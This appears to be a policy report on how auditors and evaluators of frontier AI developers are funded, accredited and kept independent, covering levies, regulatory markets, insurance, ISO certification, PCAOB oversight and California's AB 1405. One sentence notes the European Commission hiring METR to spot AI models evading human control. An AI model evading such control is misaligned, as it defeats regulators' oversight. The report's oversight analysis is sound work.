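- **Rented computers.** Several leading developers rent much of their computing power, and rent is not capital spending. If a medium developer rented $40 billion of its $50 billion in computing, its levy would fall from $25 million to $5 million. The formula should count both.
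- **Bad years.** If capital spending halved, the levy would bring in $85 million. After the same 30% in deductions, $59.5 million would remain, which is not quite enough for four audits. A regulator could build up a reserve, or work out the cost of the audits first and divide it among the developers.
- **Dependence on the regulator.** An assessor with one $15 million audit and $5 million of other income would get 75% of its money from the levy. It might hesitate to report a danger that the regulator had dismissed. The regulator should have to give reasons for removing an assessor from the list, and someone else should hear appeals.

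The small developers pay $10 million each for an audit that costs $15 million, so the large ones subsidise them. That seems fair if the largest models create the largest risks. But a small developer can also build a dangerous model, and less should not be spent on its audit just because it contributes less.

### Public evaluators and public contracts

A government can employ evaluators itself, as Britain and the United States do, or hire private ones. The European Commission has hired METR and other outside specialists to help its regulators recognise signs that AI models are evading human control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). METR describes its arrangement with the Commission as a technical assistance contract that provides a small part of its income. METR also lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters.

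In such a contract, the public body, not the developer, chooses and pays the assessor. But METR also needs the goodwill of the developers, who give it free tokens. If its advice to the Commission led to a fine for one of them, that developer could cut off access for METR's other research. A public body that hires evaluators should therefore be able to obtain the models itself and pass them on, so that the evaluators do not need the developer's permission.

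Public evaluators depend on their government, and a government that relies on AI for economic growth may not welcome a report that delays a popular model. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and shown little wish to slow an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. Fixed terms for evaluators' directors, a protected budget and a right to publish would matter in such circumstances. Trump's stance is not, however, evidence that anyone has put pressure on American government evaluators.

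Low public pay may be a bigger practical problem. Developers can offer far higher salaries, as well as shares, and a public evaluator who expects to go to work for a developer has the same conflict of interest as a private evaluator who is discussing a job with one.

### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets" to keep assessment private but accountable. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a low risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. It then licenses private regulators, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a voluntary version called "private governance", in which developers who accept oversight get some protection from lawsuits.

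The main argument for such a market is that legislators and officials understand advanced AI less well than the people building it, and rules written in advance soon go out of date. Private regulators can hire experts and change their methods quickly, and those with better or cheaper methods should win more customers.

Andrew Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, has turned Ball's version into model legislation for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents the system as separating the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standards. One of Freedman's colleagues at Fathom calls it "an independent crash test" in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. In the leading proposals, however, the builder usually chooses and pays the tester.

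*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, mainly objects that a verifier with strict standards risks losing customers to a more lenient rival. Because the customer is the company under examination, competition may produce more lenient methods instead of the better ones it was supposed to produce. Borrowers create a similar problem when they shop around for favorable credit ratings.

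Supporters reply that a licence prevents this. Freedman told CNBC that verifiers without government oversight could become beholden to large developers and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Both sides therefore agree about the danger but disagree about whether a government can spot a lenient verifier in time. It could do so fairly easily if it repeated some of the verifiers' tests. This would be much harder if it had to rely on their reports, since the market was created because the government lacked expertise.

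The government could also keep the licensed market but assign verifiers to developers. Private experts would still design and update the tests, so most of Hadfield's argument about knowledge would still apply. Verifiers would no longer compete for developers' business, but they could compete for the government's approval by doing accurate work. This seems better than letting developers choose their verifiers, provided the government re-checks enough work to know which verifiers are accurate.

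### Insurers as the paying customer

The AI Frontiers essay prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money when something goes wrong, whereas a verifier loses at most its reputation and its licence. The insurer would therefore have a reason to hire a strict assessor and take its findings seriously. The first German boiler association worked partly on this principle, because it both inspected and insured boilers.

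Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars in the United States. It usually buys the cars from dealers, so the manufacturer picks neither the tester nor the car. An AI assessor could not fully copy this arrangement because it could not buy an unreleased model, so the law or the insurance policy would have to guarantee access.

A researcher writing for LawAI adds that insurers can help fund precautions that protect people other than the policyholder. Suppose fireproofing a house costs $10,000 and saves the owner $6,000 in expected losses and the neighbours $8,000. The owner won't pay for it alone, but a company that insures the whole street would save $14,000, so it has a reason to contribute. This works for AI only to the extent that the insurer has to pay for harm to outsiders, which depends on strong liability laws. Koivula and Tlaie also consider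 such laws necessary.

The most serious doubt is whether insurers can price a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose a policy pays out $1 billion after a disaster. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, an annual premium of $1 million covers the expected loss. If it is 1 in 100, the premium should be $10 million. Ten years without a disaster would barely help insurers tell which premium is right, because the probability of such a run is 99% in the first case and 90% in the second. An insurance manager could therefore charge a tenth of the right premium, collect bonuses for a decade and most likely leave before anyone noticed.

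The insurer also cares only about its own share of the loss. If the disaster did $100 billion of damage, the insurer would pay 1%. The developer might not be able to pay the rest, and it cannot lose more than it has. Developers would still choose their insurers, who could compete by asking fewer questions. But a careless insurer would have to pay the claims, which makes this competition less dangerous for common, moderate losses than for rare, enormous ones.

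Insurers seem wary of covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the spread of policy terms that exclude AI and says that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. It recommends a national database of AI incidents and a government backstop, like the one for American nuclear plants, for catastrophic losses too large for the private market. A backstop would make cover easier to sell, but insurers would have less reason to investigate risks whose losses would fall mainly on the government.

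There are two other ways to find the money for large losses, each with its own conflict:

- **Catastrophe bonds.** AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers sell bonds whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. The money sits in a separate company from the start, so it will be there when needed. But developers would pay investors less if the disaster looked unlikely, so they should not choose whoever estimates the risk.
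- **Mutual insurance.** Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that if developers shared liability for each other's catastrophes, they might insure one another, as many large American law firms do. Each would then have a reason to watch its rivals closely. It might also have a reason to exaggerate a competitor's faults, and an assessor working for the group could be carrying trade secrets between its members.

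CSIS also wants governments to license IVOs, which suggests that insurance and licensed verifiers could be used together. An insurer could require a report from a licensed verifier that the insurer chooses. This may work well within a few years for fraud, data leaks and other harms that happen often enough to be counted. For rare catastrophes, a regulator that assigns the assessors and pays them from a levy looks more dependable than an insurer's estimate.

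### How much had changed by the end of 2026

Only some of the progress that Brundage and colleagues called for in January 2026 has happened. Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) that month to develop the field. METR has its new access at Anthropic, and MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that showed one way to give auditors secure access. But these are early arrangements with particular developers, and Mother Jones notes that METR's access still depends on company policy.

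The way assessors are paid has changed less than the access they get. Donors now support more work and Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding, but the leading developers still choose their own assessors. The Illinois audit law, which AVERI supported, apparently also lets developers choose and pay their auditors.

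## Certifying assessors and policing the certificate

When a developer chooses its own assessor, another body can still examine that assessor. The best-established system for this in AI applies to bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to control its AI. A company that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 pays a certifying body to audit its management system. An accreditation body examines the certifying body against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for such bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI.

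### How a certifying body becomes accredited

Most accreditation bodies follow roughly the steps below. The paperwork for the document review comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form used by NABCB, India's national accreditation board.

1. **Application.** The certifying body states which standards it wants to certify against and describes its business. The accreditor should find out at this point who owns it and what else it sells.
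2. **Document review.** For every clause in the standards, the applicant names the document in which it meets the requirement. The accreditor's reviewers mark each clause "yes" or "no" and comment, and the form leaves room for two rounds of replies.
3. **Interviews and files.** Reviewers question staff and open a sample of past audit files. They can compare declarations of interest with the list of who worked on each audit.
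4. **Witnessed audit.** Reviewers watch the applicant's team audit a real client, and see whether the auditors ask hard questions or drift into giving advice.
5. **Decision.** People who took no part in the review decide whether to grant accreditation. They have no friendships with the applicant's staff to protect and no earlier judgement to defend.
6. **Publication.** The accreditor adds the certifying body to a public register, with the exact scope of its accreditation.
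7. **Surveillance.** Reviewers return at intervals to open newer files and watch more audits.
8. **Suspension or withdrawal.** If the certifying body does not correct a serious failure, the accreditor suspends it, narrows its scope or withdraws the accreditation.

The certifying body then assesses its own clients in a similar way. Someone outside the audit team decides on each certificate. Certificates normally last three years, and auditors return at least once a year.

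Suppose an auditor advised a company in the spring and joined the team auditing it in the autumn. The document review would not reveal this, because it covers the certifying body's written policy, which almost certainly forbids the practice. If the body carried out 200 audits that year and reviewers opened ten audit files at random, they would have a 5% chance of opening the file for that audit. They would do better to ask which auditors also work as consultants and open the files for those auditors' audits.

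### The conflict rules in the ISO standards

ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifying bodies from selling advice on management systems. Under ISO/IEC 42006, they also may not advise their AI clients on managing information security, data protection or risk. They may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. They may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They may teach courses open to the public if they use only generic, publicly available information, but they may not run in-house courses for a client.

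When advice or internal audits have created a conflict, the recognised remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying that client or using that auditor. Staff must disclose any situation they know of that could create a conflict. The certifying body may not use them unless it can demonstrate that no conflict exists, so it should keep a person off the audit if there is doubt.

The standard is vaguer about money. A certifying body must evaluate its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but the standard sets no figure for dependence on one client, unlike the accountants' code, which has thresholds of 15% and 30%. Two accreditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same certifying body.

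Freelance auditors are another weak point. A certifying body may not outsource audits to a consultancy, but the ban does not cover individuals it contracts as auditors. *Question 33.1 Impartiality*, a query to European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors, describes several certifying bodies where most of the contracted auditors also worked as consultants. According to another query, many such auditors sign contracts through their own one-person consultancies, so it is unclear whether the certifying body has hired a person or a firm. The same query describes a case in which one of a certifying body's auditors was checking a client while another was apparently advising it. An AI scheme could avoid the ambiguity by treating an auditor and any business the auditor owns as the same party.

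Accreditors can reduce disagreements by giving reviewers worked examples. ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, issued a table that lists, for each type of conflict, an example, a way to investigate it and a ruling on whether it is acceptable. AI accreditors could copy this format and add cases such as free use of a developer's models and unsold shares in a private developer.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifying bodies to have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to the client's turnover. This could be a problem for a small assessor whose client is a very large developer. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors may turn down the riskiest systems because they could face liability far larger than their fees. They propose legal protection for auditors who follow established best practice, as long as someone remains liable if an audited system does harm.

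### What an ISO certificate does not cover

Brown explains that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company's management system meets the standard. It is not evidence that a frontier model is safe. Brown gives the example of a company with excellent documentation whose hiring model still produces biased results. Similarly, a developer could follow a written procedure for testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons, keep perfect records and deserve its certificate, even though the tests were too weak to find the danger.

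Brown's firm sells assessments of how AI systems behave, so it gains if buyers want more than a management certificate. But the standard's official scope supports the point. ISO/IEC 42006 covers only bodies that certify management systems, so an evaluator such as METR could not use it to get accreditation for testing models.

The official scope also describes this certification as "third-party". Groves and colleagues reserve that term in their glossary for reviewers who have no contract with the company they examine, so a certifying body that a developer hires is a second party by their definition. A vetter who sees "third-party certified" should ask who hired the certifier.

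A credential for people who test models would be harder to design, because the field has few settled methods to examine them on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. About two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The search ended in 2024, so the field may have matured since.

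### Five schemes compared

Demand for a credential is easy to understand. When BSI (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in Britain, it said that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, many of them AI developers, and warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI benefits from this warning because it sells the standard, trains auditors and certifies companies.

Semafor reported in 2023 that the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they audit, even though those companies may be their clients. By May 2026, according to Brown, the association was still working on its code of conduct. Brown also reports that the British government's September 2025 roadmap committed £11 million to an innovation fund for AI assurance. The government is convening a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework, as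 groundwork for professional certification or registration.

| Scheme | What it checks about conflicts | Operating in December 2026? | Who runs it | Who pays | Has anyone lost the credential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | Consulting, internal audits, staff ties and sources of income | Yes | National accreditation bodies | Companies pay certifying bodies, which pay accreditors | No known case involving AI |
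| IAAA | Nothing yet, though it plans a code | Not as a certificate | Its members | No certificate to pay for | No credential exists |
| ForHumanity | Independence and collusion, under its audit manual | Yes | ForHumanity, a non-profit | Apparently licence fees and donations | No known case |
| AEF-1 | Funding and other ties, as the evaluator reports them | Yes, through voluntary adoption | The AI Evaluator Forum | Each evaluator covers its own costs | Nobody awards one |
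| UK plan | Nothing yet, though a code of ethics is planned | No | A consortium convened by the government | The government, so far | No credential exists |

Only the ISO rules in the table have an established system of outside inspection, but they do not cover model evaluations. AEF-1 does, but it does not require anyone outside the organization to check the evaluator's answers. Sending reviewers to inspect evaluators against AEF-1 would fill much of this gap, and would probably be quicker to set up than a new standard.

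No scheme appears to have publicly withdrawn an AI auditor's credential. This is weak evidence of good conduct, because the schemes are young and some have no credential to withdraw. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed warned that certification might not standardise practice enough to make AI assurance more effective. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Brown says that clients cannot tell from the outside whether a firm is equipped to do the work, and that accreditation is the first infrastructure to build.

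Another contributor to that essay, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, accepts that people will always suspect bias in a "pay-for-play business". Sullivan proposes that accreditors make sure all audit firms follow the same rules. This helps, but accreditors charge the certifying bodies they oversee, so they too might not want to lose paying customers. A public mandate or non-profit status reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

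### Tiered accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a credential for auditors of leading AI developers. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in fields such as alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. An organisation would qualify by having credentialed staff and quality controls. People without the credential could still do narrower technical work. The programme would also offer extra training to academics, many of whom have the technical skills and would benefit from the income.

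The credential would be much better evidence of an assessor's competence than of their freedom from conflicts of interest. Someone could pass an ethics exam in March and buy shares in an AI developer in April, so buyers would also need an up-to-date declaration of interests.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's certificate to lapse when the facts behind it change. Each certificate would specify the model version, the safety settings and how people can use the model, and a material change in any of these would downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed it. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material. The same method would suit an assessor's own credential. If a developer invested in the assessor, or began to supply more than a quarter of its income, the credential could be suspended automatically until an outsider reviewed the new tie.

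They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work, fine those who seriously broke the rules and revoke their credentials. It would be a non-profit so it could pay more than a government agency, but a government would give final approval to its standards. Its inspectors could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions.

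An overseer like this could fall under the influence of AI companies, audit firms or one government. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, using varied funding sources, and giving many board seats to people from outside the AI and audit industries. Until such a body exists, they want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund watchdogs that would report on the quality of audits at least quarterly. AI companies' money would give the watchdogs a familiar conflict of interest, so it would be better to start with the other funders.

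The PCAOB does not depend on fees from the auditors it inspects. A levy on listed companies and brokers was to supply $306 million of its $362.1 million budget for the year (SEC, 2026). This removes one conflict of interest but gives the SEC, which approves the budget and the levy, a great deal of power over the PCAOB.

### What PCAOB inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year, and firms with 100 or fewer listed clients at least once every three years. Its best-known measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support the opinion it signed. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the six largest firms. The first four in the table are the Big Four.

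| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Audits of brokerage firms had a higher rate, which Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) puts at 66% in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before.

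Inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky, so these are not failure rates for all audits. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. Still, inspectors often found deficiencies even though financial auditors have detailed standards, licensing and more than 20 years of PCAOB inspections. There is little reason to expect auditors of AI developers to do better without any inspections.

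The sharp improvement in 2025 is harder to interpret. The combined rate for the Big Four fell from 20% to 8%, or from about 50 audits to 20, out of roughly 255 each year. EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, casts doubt on the improvement. Extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, and the post calculates odds of about 1 in 14,000 that the improvement was random variation.

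That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the audits improved, the inspectors became more lenient, or they chose different audits to inspect. The post suggests that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. Audit firms have 30 days to contest a draft report with the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. In 2025, all four firms' reports had the same date, but in 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms had contested theirs.

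The post describes this as speculation about a confidential process. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved greatly, so special treatment for the Big Four cannot be the whole explanation, though inspectors may have become more lenient with every firm. Much of the uncertainty comes from the secrecy. An overseer of AI auditors could avoid that uncertainty by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why, without naming the audited companies.

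### How secure the PCAOB is

The PCAOB still has its legal powers, but it has come close to losing them. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%.

The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired from EY in 2019 after 40 years there (SEC, 2026). Logothetis had been away from EY for much longer than any cooling-off period discussed earlier, and there is no evidence that Logothetis influenced EY's results. But EY's rate fell the most of the Big Four in the first reports issued under Logothetis, so an outsider could reasonably ask whether the chair took part in approving EY's report. The blog post suggests that Congress ask whether former Big Four staff at the PCAOB and SEC stayed out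 of decisions about their old firms.

An accountant facing disciplinary proceedings is also challenging the constitutionality of how the PCAOB raises money, appoints officers and judges cases. The accountant's lawyers, the New Civil Liberties Alliance, have asked a federal court to halt such proceedings, arguing in their statement *NCLA Seeks to Stop Public Company Accounting Oversight Board’s Unlawful Prosecutions* (2025) that they deny the right to a jury trial. In June 2026, an appeals court ruled only that the accountant could not sue anonymously, as King & Spalding's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Denial of Pseudonymity in Constitutional Challenge to PCAOB* (2026) reports. The main questions appear to remain open.

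Enforcement could also move to the SEC. In March 2026 the SEC advertised jobs in a new group that will investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the group may replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer, although the SEC has not said so. One possible reason is that the PCAOB has to keep its cases confidential until they end. The SEC's chief accountant said that firms therefore try to prolong them, which delays bad publicity for years.

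The PCAOB is still active in enforcement. In November it reorganised its enforcement staff into five units, including a "Super Intelligence Unit" (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* puts the board's penalties in auditing cases at $17.6 million in 2025, half the 2024 total but above the average for 2020 to 2024.

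Its inspections are changing too. In September 2026 the board voted to ease its standard for how audit firms control the quality of their work (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC has approved the changes, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The chair also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality-control systems (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*).

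This would make the inspections more like ISO certification and give them the same weakness, since a firm can have good procedures and still do a bad audit. An overseer of AI auditors should read their procedures but also keep repeating some of their tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

The PCAOB's difficulties are a good argument for the multinational board that Brundage and colleagues suggest. A new overseer would also need a budget fixed for several years and staggered terms of office. But these protections would make a bad overseer harder to remove.

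### Audits that never took place

BF Borgers, a Colorado accounting firm, was registered with the PCAOB and signed audit reports for hundreds of companies. In May 2024 the SEC charged the firm and its owner with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, presented them as new, and recorded planning meetings that had never happened. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and to stop auditing listed companies permanently.

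These were audit reports, not ISO certificates, but investors relied on them in the same way. The case is a useful warning because the firm was registered and its files contained the expected documents, so a reviewer with a checklist might have found nothing missing. No similar case involving an AI auditor appears to be public.

### Signs of failure and what to do about them

A certificate can lose its value long before anyone proves fraud. Each warning sign below can have an innocent explanation, so it should lead to a closer look rather than an immediate penalty.

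| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor almost never reports a serious problem | Its clients are unusually careful | Repeat some of its tests |
| Clients leave after a bad report | They found a cheaper assessor | Compare departures after good and bad reports |
| Declarations are old, or the same every year | Nothing has changed | Compare them with staff moves and new investments |
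| The certifier depends on a few of the organisations it certifies | The market is small | Find out what share of its income each provides, and who could overrule it |

A clean record is more suspicious the longer it is. If honest assessors find a serious problem in 30% of their audits, an honest assessor has a 34% chance of finding none in three audits, but only about a 3% chance of finding none in ten. Most AI auditors have done too few full audits for this test to mean much, so an overseer would have to pool several years of results.

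Switching assessors is harder to detect because a single report doesn't reveal it. If six of the ten clients who received bad reports from an assessor left, but only four of the 40 who received good ones did, price alone would be an unlikely explanation. American listed companies have to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI developers would let the new assessor and the public ask what the old one had found.

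**Re-checks** are the most direct remedy, but small samples often miss fake audits. If 5% of a certifier's audits were fake, a random sample of ten would include at least one 40% of the time, and a sample of 30 would include at least one 79% of the time. Reviewers can improve these odds by choosing audits that finished suspiciously quickly or involved a very profitable client. They should also seek evidence outside the audit file, for example by asking the audited company's staff whether the auditors interviewed them.

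Public registers make stale information easier to spot. A useful entry would show the date of the latest declaration, the scope of the credential, the assessor's owners, any client that provides a large share of the assessor's income, and any past suspensions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker for developers, showing each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions.

Threatening to withdraw an assessor's credential is credible only if the overseer is willing to do it, which is difficult when there are few assessors. Smaller penalties help. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private unless the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. It published such criticisms in two cases in September (PCAOB, 2026). An overseer of AI auditors could do the same, and could bar an assessor from taking new clients before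 withdrawing its credential.

Withdrawing a credential does not correct the reports an assessor has already issued. After the SEC acted against BF Borgers, the firm's clients had to find new auditors and have some of their old accounts audited again. An assessed AI model may already be in use, or the developer may have replaced it. The overseer should mark every affected report in the register on the day it withdraws the credential, and give the developer a deadline for a new assessment of any model still in use.

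## What the law requires of AI auditors

Certification is mostly voluntary, but a few laws now specify who may audit AI and which ties disqualify an auditor. California's are the most specific. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a mandatory register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law covers trainers.

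Neither law requires developers to be audited. An earlier California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A draft of SB 53 also required independent audits from 2030, but according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that requirement was one of several cuts made in response to opponents. So California has written rules for auditors but apparently doesn't require leading developers to hire them. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers to be audited every year from 2028.

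### Who has to register

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. Unpaid audits also require registration, because the law covers conducting an audit as well as selling one.

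Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires would probably be a covered audit. Measuring whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon probably would not, because that tests the model and not the developer's controls. Much of the work that METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research do today may therefore fall outside the law and its conflict rules. Even if an evaluator is registered, a vetter should ask whether the particular job is a covered audit.

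The law defines an "AI auditor" as someone who assesses an AI system "on behalf of a third party", so it is unclear whether a non-profit that examines a developer on its own initiative is one. Read literally, the ban on unregistered audits could also cover a developer's internal audit staff, which the legislature probably did not intend. The agency could settle both points by regulation.

To register, an auditor must give its business name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certificates it holds, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure, which may leave out trade secrets. It must report material changes within 90 days. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

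Nothing on that list concerns owners, investors, donors or major clients. Someone who looks up an auditor in the register will learn which standards it applies but not whether a developer owns part of it. The agency could fix this at little cost by adding the auditor's declaration of interests to the entry, if its power to make regulations allows it.

Registration may be expensive for small organisations. The agency can charge annual fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors shared that cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. Fees on that scale would favour large consultancies, though the final scheme may cost a different amount and the state could cover part of it from general taxation.

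### The conflict rules in AB 1405

Under the main rule, an auditor must turn down a covered audit if any financial, business, employment or other tie "would reasonably be expected" to compromise its independence or objectivity. Reasonable compensation for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. The rule resembles the outsider test in financial auditing but lacks the fixed limits used there, since the law sets no percentage limit on fee dependence and does not ban owning shares outright. The law also does not mention contingent fees, though a fee that rose with a good result would be hard to call reasonable compensation.

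In the law, "auditor" means the person, partnership or corporation that registers, which will usually be a firm. One of the firm's evaluators could therefore own $2 million of the developer's shares while the firm itself owns none. The law separately requires impartial judgement in planning and reporting every audit, and a regulator could reasonably treat a team member's shares as a breach of that duty. But the rules that specifically mention individuals cover only their past and future jobs. The agency may adopt further professional standards, and the most useful first one would be a clear rule on shares owned by members of the audit team.

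An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. This ban on self-review has no time limit, so it is stricter than the two-year wait common among certifying bodies. A firm that built a developer's monitoring system in 2027 could not audit that system in 2031.

The rule may conflict with another part of the same law, which requires the auditor to describe, "if appropriate", measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency it finds. At the next audit, the auditor may have to judge a fix it suggested. A sentence of advice is probably not "materially designing" a safeguard, but a detailed specification might be. ISO/IEC 42006 avoids the problem by forbidding certifying bodies from recommending specific solutions. An auditor working under both sets of rules could describe the kind of measure needed and leave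 the design to someone else.

Two rules deal with jobs:

- A firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, the client employed that person in a role with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek, solicit, negotiate for or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

The first rule is narrower than it looks. A person who left a developer's sales team last month could immediately join an audit of its safety framework. Someone who built one of the developer's safeguards must wait a year, but could then apparently assess that same safeguard, because the ban on self-review covers the audit firm's work and not what its staff did in earlier jobs. The rule also refers to people the client "employed", so it might not cover a former contractor. The general test could still apply in each case, but the firm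 would be judging its own staff under a vague standard.

The second rule covers sending an application as well as discussing an offer. An evaluator who was discussing a job with a developer, as one METR evaluator was with Anthropic, would therefore break the rule if the evaluation were a covered audit. The rule stops applying when the person's part in the audit ends.

### What changed from the 2025 version

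The version of AB 1405 that the legislature considered in 2025 had blunter rules, which California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) sets out.

| | 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | No financial interest in the client apart from the audit fee | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity |
| Own work | No specific rule | Banned, with no time limit |
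| Auditing a former employer | Banned for 12 months, whatever the job | Banned for 12 months for people who had a material role in what the audit covers |
| Joining the client | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only during the audit |
| Confidential information | Disclosure only with the client's written permission or in listed cases | No specific rule |
| False statements | No knowing, material misrepresentation in the report | No specific rule, but the auditor signs a statement of compliance |

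Some of these changes are improvements. The 2025 ban on financial interests arguably covered an auditor with a few dollars of a client's shares in an index fund, but might not have covered one that depended on the client's goodwill for other business. The ban on self-review fills a gap. Dropping the confidentiality rule may also help readers, because the old wording could have stopped an auditor from publishing evidence even if its contract didn't address publication. Under the enacted law, what an auditor can publish will mostly depend on its contract.

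The loss of the 12-month ban on auditors joining a client weakens the law. The committee described the two employment bans as a way "to prevent possible collusion". An auditor can now apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, and anyone planning to do so has a reason to please the client during the audit. The law would cover an email to the client's recruiter during that time, but not an intention the auditor keeps private.

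The ban also had drawbacks. The 2025 bill had to override California's usual refusal to enforce such restrictions, and a year's exclusion from every job at a client would have been hard on junior staff. A ban limited to the people who led the audit or wrote its conclusions would have kept most of the benefit. An assessor can still put this narrower ban in its own staff policy, subject to legal advice on whether California would enforce it.

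### Reports, complaints and penalties

The auditor must give the client a report on each covered audit. The report must include the scope and objectives, the results with supporting documents, and whether the client followed its internal safety standards. It must also describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, so an auditor that had four days instead of 20 would have to say what it missed. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit complied with the law, and keep the records for at least ten years.

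The report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The report does not have to list the auditor's ties either. The signed statement implies that the auditor met the independence rules, but a reader would have to ask which ties the auditor considered and why it judged them harmless.

Enforcement depends heavily on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency "may" investigate. If it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Attorney General. It can also remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the violation. From 2029, a removed auditor would no longer be able to do covered work. But AB 1405 sets no fines of its own and doesn't provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's. The auditor's employees are best placed to notice a hidden conflict, and the law forbids the auditor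 to silence or punish those who report violations.

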